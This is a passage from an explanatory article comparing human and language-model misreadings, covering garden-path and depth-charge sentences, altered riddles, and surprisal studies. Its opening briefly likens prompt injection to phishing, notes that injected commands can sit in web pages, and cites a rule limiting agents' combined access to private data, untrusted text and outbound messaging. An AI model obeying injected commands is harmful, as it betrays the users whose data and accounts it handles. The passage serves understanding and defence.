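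People do worse when the outside evidence is missing or false. Forged letters work because the forger controls the signature and letterhead, and a fraudulent email can copy a manager's name and manner. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, describes prompt injection as phishing for AI. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells training against such fraud, but the comparison is partly fair because in both cases a stranger borrows the authority of someone the reader trusts. However, prompt injection requires less forgery. A fraudster has to make the email look as if it came from the manager, whereas an injected command can sit in a web page that everyone recognizes as a web page and that software has tagged as one.

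None of these studies tested people and models on the same forgeries, so we can't tell which are fooled more often. People can check a message by phoning the manager, which depends less on careful reading. Help Net Security describes a similar safeguard for agents, a rule from Meta. Unless a person approves its actions, an agent may have at most two of these three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to send messages out.

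## How human misreadings compare with those of models

People misread text even when nobody is trying to fool them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Writers tend to check an instruction by imagining how another person would read it, so they catch only the model errors that a person would also make.

### Why people misread

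People predict as they read. They spend less time on a word that the context makes likely, and a strong expectation can make them miss a word that doesn't fit. For example, readers may not notice the error in a question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark, because the story is familiar and Moses is similar enough to Noah.

*The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a similar error with a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question as valid, even though they know he was a jazz musician. They perceived the name correctly, so they must have gone wrong in fitting it to the rest of the question. This error was as common as the one about Moses, and a question that combined both kinds of resemblance caused more errors than either.

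People stop interpreting once they have a meaning that works, and look harder only if something prompts them to. Psychologists call this good-enough reading. Early chatbots had similar trouble. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 mishandled a question about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports the same trouble with false presuppositions in general, which are untrue things that a question takes for granted.

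A noisy-channel reader who decided that the questioner meant Noah would also answer "two", so the answer alone can't show whether someone corrected the slip or missed it. But people who noticed the slip would probably not accept the question as valid, so at least some of those who accepted it must have missed the slip.

Another cause is limited working memory, which holds words while a reader works out how they fit together. Emura and Sugawara put sums between the words of sentences and tested both people and models. Without sums, people correctly answered 95% of questions about plausible sentences and 92% about implausible ones like "The cocktail blended the bartender". When they also had to solve the sums, they scored 82% and 75%. The gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, as expected if busy readers rely more on what usually happens. Only 14 of the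 33 participants did the task well enough to be included, so the evidence is weak, though it agrees with larger studies of people under mental load.

### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

Nearly everyone takes this sentence to mean that people should treat every head injury, however slight. Its literal meaning is the opposite, which a sentence with a more sensible verb makes easier to see:

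1. "Too trivial to be treated" means so trivial that nobody can expect treatment for it.
2. "No head injury is too trivial to be treated" denies that any head injury is like that. Every head injury, however trivial, can therefore get treatment.
3. Replacing "treated" with "ignored" changes the verb and leaves the structure alone.
4. The new sentence therefore means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial.

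Linguists call "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" a depth-charge sentence. It is hard partly because "no", "too", "trivial" and "ignored" are all negative in some way, and a reader has to track how they combine. The phrase "too trivial to be ignored" also oddly treats triviality as a reason for paying attention. Readers strongly expect the opposite of the sentence's literal meaning, because hardly anyone recommends ignoring head injuries. A very similar sentence, "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored", has the meaning they expect.

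A reader who gets the literal meaning of this sentence wrong probably still understands what the writer meant. Anyone who writes it almost certainly wants people to take head injuries seriously, so a strictly literal reader would misunderstand nearly everyone who wrote it. A test that marks the literal answer as correct measures attention to the words and may penalise a good guess about intent.

*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) compared the probabilities that four older models, including GPT-3, gave to depth-charge sentences and two other kinds of illusion. No model consistently gave higher probabilities to the sentences that trick people, and no model's probabilities reliably followed the literal meaning.

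### Seven difficult structures

A garden-path sentence misleads readers through its word order. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, until they reach "ran", whose subject can only be the deer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people questions about such sentences and about reworded versions. People were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but 37.0% of the time on questions such as whether the man hunted the deer.

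People did better when the noun was an unlikely object of the first verb, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", and this mattered more than the order of the clauses. They also did better with verbs like "wash", which make sense without an object because a boy can wash himself. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 78%.

Later that year, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the comparison to seven structures and 31 models from five families. They collected 5,380 human answers, ten for each sentence, and each person saw only one sentence. People averaged 28.3% on the difficult sentences. They ran GPT-5 at low and high effort because users can't switch its thinking off.

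| Structure | Example and question | Right answer | People | GPT-5, low effort | Change at high effort, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path, object or subject | "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 32% | +55 |
| Garden path, noun or verb | "The complex houses married soldiers." Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5% | 45% | +36 |
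| Garden path, object or new clause | "The policeman saw the lights were off." Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7% | 45% | +47 |
| Garden path, shortened relative clause | "The chef hired last month worked overtime." Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7% | 65% | +29 |
| Depth charge | "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 83% | −1 |
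| Nested clauses | "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% | 0 |
| Similar nouns | "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain." Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% | −1 |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other three structures. High effort raised its overall average from 65.6% to 88.9%, and nearly all the gain came from garden-path sentences. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain the low scores, since GPT-5 made no mistakes on the sentences with similar nouns, where the right answer is also "no".

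Some of the "wrong" answers are reasonable, however. Each difficult sentence had an easier counterpart, and for the deer sentence it was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." Its grammar is not misleading, yet people scored only 19.1% on this kind of counterpart. They evidently inferred that the man was hunting the deer, which is likely enough. In their earlier study, the researchers concede that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". Similarly, a policeman who saw that the lights were off arguably saw the lights. The sentence about the chef is a better test, because a reader who thinks that the chef did the hiring has reversed the roles.

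Larger models were more like people in which structures they got wrong most often. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions, scored higher on garden paths (65.7%) than on the other structures (54.3%). Llama-90B scored 33.3% on garden paths and 74.7% on the others. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the human order of difficulty most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

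### Discarding a reading

Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the structures make different demands on the reader. Nested clauses and similar nouns strain working memory, and a model has far more of it than a person. Depth-charge sentences also require some logic. A garden-path sentence takes little memory, but the reader has to discard an interpretation. The researchers did not test this explanation.

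*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), which studied 24 open models, provides some evidence that models retain a misreading after later words rule it out. A language model computes its internal state for each word when it reaches that word and never revises it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the model has already processed "the deer" as something the man hunted by the time it reaches "ran". That state stays in the context, and the model can still use it when processing later words.

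Ding tested whether a rejected reading lingers in models by following a garden-path sentence with an unrelated opening such as "While the nurse washed". If it lingers, the model should become more likely to continue with an object, as in "washed the baby". After Ding allowed for punctuation and the choice of verb, the garden path roughly doubled the odds of an object in the average model, which was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the misread noun really was the object. People show a similar effect. In a 2006 experiment that Ding cites, they completed such openings with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden path, and 29.1% of the time after the same sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading.

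To locate the trace, Ding replaced the internal states for "the deer" with those from the version with the comma. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the effect. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The models represented the right structure by the end of the sentence, but still used the wrong one when processing later text.

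This supports the idea that models fail to discard readings, but it doesn't explain their wrong answers. The sentences that left the strongest traces were not the ones on which a model most often gave the wrong answer that the man hunted the deer, so the lingering readings and the wrong answers may have separate causes.

The same thing happens with plain corrections, which matter more to anyone writing instructions. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the withdrawn statement still made later predictions of Thursday more likely. The odds of Thursday against Monday were about 2 to 10 times higher, depending on the model, than with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. Deleting the old statement is safer than adding a correction after it.

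### Reading times and surprisal

Reading times measure human difficulty more finely than right and wrong answers do. According to surprisal theory, the time people take to read a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Surprisals calculated from language models predict reading times fairly well on ordinary text. In garden-path sentences, they predict where people slow down but not how much.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* works through the sentence "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Here someone fed the girl lamb, as "The girl who was fed the lamb" would make clear. Without "who was", people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the two words after it. For GPT-2, the surprisal of those words rises by about 4 bits, which makes them 16 times less probable. In ordinary sentences each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds, so the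 predicted delay is

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

which is nearly 40 times too small.

Models might predict "was" more strongly than people do because they keep more interpretations open. A reader can fit "was" into the sentence after keeping both possibilities in mind, but not after settling on the girl doing the feeding. The May 2026 study tested this explanation with 20 models that build explicit sentence structures, because the researchers could limit how many structures each one kept, from 1 to 1,000. Limits of about 2 to 10 produced the largest predicted delays, as expected, though a limit of 1 produced the smallest because the few structures that survived were poor ones. But every predicted delay was far shorter than the human one, even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct reading. The models still gave "was" too high a probability after a reading that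 makes it ungrammatical.

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Surprisal predicted the extra reading time well when readers' eyes moved on from the critical word, but not when they went back to reread. It also failed to predict how much more often readers went back. The researchers conclude that surprisal accounts for routine reading, but that detecting or repairing a mistake takes extra effort that surprisal does not capture.

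*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterargument. Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals matched human reading times on garden paths. The adjusted models then captured the delays on new sentences with different verbs, and predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before. This shows that probabilities that would explain the delays exist, but not that people have those probabilities in their heads. The models were trained on the delays, so they may have learned to assign high surprisal where readers slowed down to reanalyse the sentence, not because the word surprised them. Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could now refute surprisal theory.

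If people need a separate step to repair a misreading, a thinking mode might give models something similar, since it lets them go over the sentence again in writing. GPT-5's large gains on garden-path sentences fit that idea. But thinking lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 27 points on sentences like the one about the deer, so going over a sentence again helps only some models.

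### Riddles with the trick removed

People and models can also fail in opposite directions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles from the internet so that the plain answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

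Nine models answered every question ten times. A hundred people answered six questions each, on paper.

| | Original riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered versions, while people did so in 12% of theirs. Of the models' wrong answers to those versions, 90.8% involved a trick that wasn't there. People more often made the opposite mistake, taking the question at face value in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles.

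Memorization explains part of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that had memorized more riddles also solved more of the originals. Each standard deviation increase in a model's recall of a particular riddle raised its odds of solving the original by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered version by 24%, which is the effect expected from an overly strong prior. But Gemini recalled as much as Claude and still did slightly better than people on the altered versions, so a model that has memorized a riddle can evidently still recognize when the old answer no longer applies.

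All nine models ran with thinking mode off, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results cover only quick answers. The same models might do better with thinking on, which helped with altered puzzles in the experiments in the section on familiar patterns.

The human results are limited in a different way, because the researchers discarded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle. Most of the remaining participants, unlike the models, therefore had no stock answer to mislead them. People who do have one can be misled too, as when the Moses question changes one detail of a familiar question and people often miss the change. A fairer test would give the altered riddles to people who know the originals well. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is good evidence that models apply old answers where they don't belong, but weaker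 evidence that people avoid this mistake.

People's scores also depend on which answers count as correct. Some riddles have sensible answers that the researchers had not expected, such as that the cowboy arrived just after midnight and left later the same day. Accepting such answers raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The two opposite patterns remained whether or not these answers were accepted.

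### Making the comparison fair

In the study of seven structures, people read one word at a time, each shown for 400 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond gap. The ten-word sentence about the deer took five seconds, and they could not go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missed deadline counted as a mistake. Models had access to the whole sentence throughout, along with worked examples of other questions and answers.

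People would surely have done better with the sentence on paper. The eye-tracking results show that readers go back when a garden path misleads them, and this display prevented that. Their score of 36.9% on sentences with similar nouns is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, so it can hardly be a measure of how well people understand such sentences. The study shows which structures cause trouble under pressure, but it can't show that GPT-5 reads nested clauses better than a person who has the sentence on paper.

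Other comparisons have favoured people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses an experiment in which people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a modest amount of context, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those people had faced. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that a more demanding test of the same ability lowers scores, especially for small models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a reader can do (competence) and how well it does on a particular test (performance).

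The same task can measure different things in people and models. Ding ran the 2006 sentence-completion experiment on models without adjusting for punctuation, and the result reversed in most Llama and Qwen models. After a garden-path sentence, some models left out commas and so wrote garden-path sentences of their own, which people could not do because they had answered aloud. These sentences made up as much as 29% of the completions and were counted as evidence that the rejected reading had gone. When they were excluded, every model showed the human pattern.

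In one of the best-known early comparisons, Dentella and colleagues asked seven models and 400 people simple questions, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The models as a group did no better than chance and often changed their answers when asked again, which people almost never did. The best model, ChatGPT-4, scored 83%. The researchers concluded that models did not understand language as people do, and pointed out that 51 of the people had made no mistakes. But this compares the best of seven models with the best 51 of 400 people. GPT-5 has since had near-perfect scores on harder sentences, with nested clauses and similar nouns, so the result describes models from that period.

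The table below sorts errors by how people compare with the stronger models tested. Human figures from the study of seven structures include the effects of the time limit.

| | Error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Keeping a reading that the sentence rules out | 26% correct on garden paths | GPT-5 47% correct at low effort, far better at high effort |
| Shared | Missing a changed detail in a familiar question | Often answer "two" to the Moses question | 51% correct on altered riddles without thinking |
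| Shared | Missing an unstated requirement | 28.5% would walk to the car wash | Common in early 2026, rare in the best models by July |
| Shared | Recalling the ends of a list better than the middle | Well established | Common, but not in every model |
| Mainly human | Losing track of nested clauses | 32% correct | GPT-5 98% correct |
| Mainly human | Reversing a depth-charge sentence, often in line with the writer's intent | 28% correct | GPT-5 83% correct |
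| Mainly human | Missing the trick in an unfamiliar riddle | 50.5% correct | 84.9% correct, partly from memory |
| Mainly model | Finding a trick where there is none | 12% of answers to altered riddles | About 50% |
| Mainly model | Changing the answer when the same question comes again | Almost never on simple sentences | Common in models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Mainly model | Responding to strings that look like gibberish | Few people could read them | Several models answered many of them as if they were ordinary requests |
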